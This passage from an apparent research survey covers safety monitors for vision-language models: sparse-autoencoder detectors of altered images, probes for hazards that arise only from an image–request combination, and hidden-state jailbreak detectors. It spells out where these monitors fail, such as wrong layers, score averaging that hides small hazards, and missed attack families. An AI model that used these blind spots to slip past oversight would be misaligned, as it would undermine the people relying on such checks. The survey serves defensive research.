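where TopK keeps the $K$ largest features and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to $h$. For use inside the language model, the training data should include both kinds of token, and *Line of Sight* (2025) describes training on 1.5 billion tokens drawn from images and text.

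SAEgis, the detector in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), applies this to altered images in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. It always uses the prompt "Describe this image." and reads only image tokens. From 32,768 features, it selects the 256 that respond most strongly to known altered images compared with clean ones. It then counts how many of these are active at an average image token:

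$$N = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\sum_{i=1}^{256}\mathbf{1}[a_{i,t} > 0],$$

where $T$ is the set of image tokens and $a_{i,t}$ the activation of feature $i$ at token $t$. An image counts as altered if $N$ exceeds a threshold that 98% of clean development images stay below.

Of nine locations in the model, SAEgis detected attacks best at two early encoder blocks and the connector. Combining all three kept precision and recall above 90% in most cases when the features and the test images came from different sets of pictures, such as ordinary photographs and medical scans. A simpler detector based on whole hidden states fell to about 70% precision. With a new attack method, SAEgis became much worse at the connector but still worked well at the first encoder block. Screening at several depths is therefore safer, although the tests covered only three attack methods.

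Half of the test images were altered, so precision would be much lower in ordinary use if altered images are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is altered, and a detector catches 90% of those with a false-alarm rate of 2%. Among a million images, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 19,980, so about 4% of its alarms would be real. The threshold is also uncertain because it comes from 100 clean images and depends largely on their two highest scores.

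An alarm also does not show which answers the alteration will change, since an altered image can mislead a model on some questions but not others.

### A harmless photograph and a harmless request

Screening the image alone cannot catch a danger that depends on the request. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of such cases, in which every image and every request is harmless by itself. One photograph shows a railing at the edge of a cliff. "Can I stand behind the railing?" is a safe request, but replacing "behind" with "beyond" makes the combination dangerous.

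When the image comes before the question, the states at the image positions are the same for both requests. A probe at those positions therefore flags both or neither. It gets exactly one right, so it scores 50% on pairs like this however well it recognizes cliffs, and a probe on the words "Can I stand" does no better.

The states first differ at "beyond". That position can attend to the photograph, but "railing" comes later, and standing beyond something else in the picture might be safe, so a probe there could at best predict the rest. "Railing" is the first position with access to both the photograph and the whole phrase. This follows from the causal mask, but it does not show that the model represents the danger by that point.

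Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues asked three models to judge each combination as safe or unsafe, and copied states from the safe run into the unsafe one. The verdict depended on the changed word in early layers, on the text after it in middle layers, and on the answer position from layer 45 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, layer 19 of 28 in InternVL3-8B and layer 26 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B. Knockout results were consistent with this. Removing the direct link from the answer position to the changed word had little effect, but blocking the answer position from the text after that word removed about half or more of the difference between the safe and unsafe verdicts.

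Probes at the answer position predicted the model's own verdict with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) above 0.9, shortly before or at the layer where that position began to determine the verdict. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe input gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a second benchmark, patching all the text after the image changed the verdict several layers earlier. Probes on the question tokens might therefore give an earlier warning, but this is an inference.

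The next table includes 60 more pairs in which the request stays the same and a small part of the image changes. For example, the user asks "Can I cross now?" and the traffic light is either green or red.

| Result | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images judged safe (of 60) | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Of these, hazard recognized when asked about it | 19 | 30 | 12 |
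| Safe images judged unsafe (of 60) | 8 | 8 | 22 |
| First layer where the probe exceeds 0.9 (changed word / changed image) | 42 / 40 | 18 / 18 | 22 / 20 |
| Last-layer probe's AUROC for the correct label (changed word / changed image) | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.92 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.77 |

Gemma missed the fewest dangers but raised false alarms on 37% of the safe images. In a separate test with no request, it labeled 23 of the 60 unsafe images as unsafe, so its responses often depend on the image alone.

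The last row shows the main weakness of a probe at the answer position. The probe predicts the correct label about as well as the model's own verdict does, so it repeats most of the model's mistakes. In 61 of the 78 missed cases, the model recognized the hazard when asked about it directly, for instance when asked whether the light was red. In nearly all of these cases, the states at the changed part of the image shifted as far toward "unsafe" as they did in cases the model judged correctly. The states at the text after the image shifted only 9–20% as far.

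A probe at the image positions could therefore detect a red light that the verdict does not reflect, but it would also raise an alarm when the user only wants a description of the street. These results suggest that a better monitor might combine a list of hazards from the image positions with a separate check of the request, but this design is untested. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues tested a repair that strengthens attention from the text to the image tokens that most push the verdict toward "unsafe". It raised the number of correctly judged pairs from 66 to 93 of 180 across the three models.

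In all these prompts, the instruction to judge safety came before the image, so the image tokens could attend to it. The best layers for a probe may differ in ordinary chats, which have no such instruction.

### Detectors that read hidden states

Other detectors look for signs that the model is about to refuse. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was designed to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It uses the logit lens at the last prompt position to measure how closely each layer's output matches a list of refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot". Adding up the matches over the most informative layers gave an average AUROC across four datasets of 0.922 for LLaVA, 0.903 for CogVLM and 0.826 for Qwen-VL.

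The refusal signal peaked in later layers for jailbreaks that included generated images than for text-only ones, so a monitor tuned on text may read the wrong layers. *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) reports a starker difference in Llama 3.2 Vision. In layers 9 to 20, the states at the last position clearly separated malicious from harmless text, but not when the harmful content was in the image. The test compared only the overall similarity of states, so a trained probe might still find a difference.

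Newer detectors reportedly rank attacks above ordinary prompts almost perfectly. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of at least 0.9997 for LLaVA on each of five attacks. But AUROC does not give the false-alarm rate at the threshold an operator chooses, and a detector with a high AUROC can still miss an entire type of attack. For example, if ten attack types are equally common, and nine always score above ordinary prompts while the tenth always scores below them, the AUROC is 0.90 even though the detector misses the tenth type at any useful threshold.

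In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found both problems in text models. They tested four detectors on four models and 12 families of jailbreak. Thresholds set on curated harmless prompts often produced too many false alarms on real users' prompts. Resetting the thresholds helped, but it revealed attack families that the detectors rarely caught, in some cases despite a high AUROC. They recommend measuring false alarms on realistic traffic and measuring detection rates separately for each attack family. The same advice should apply to vision-language models, where ordinary traffic also varies in its images.

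A monitor's reliability also depends on how it combines scores from many tokens. The linear probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) check text as a model writes it and average the scores over neighboring tokens, so that a single spike does not trigger an alarm. Averaging over a whole image could hide a hazard that covers few tokens. In Gemma-3-12B, the changed region in Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues' images typically covered about 15 of 256 tokens. If those tokens scored 2 and the rest scored 0, the average would be 0.12.

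Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but it requires a probe trained to score individual tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that, in text models, a probe trained at the last token did worse in every case when it was applied to all tokens and the highest score was used. For images, this suggests training the probe at the image positions where it will run.

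Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense, according to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026).
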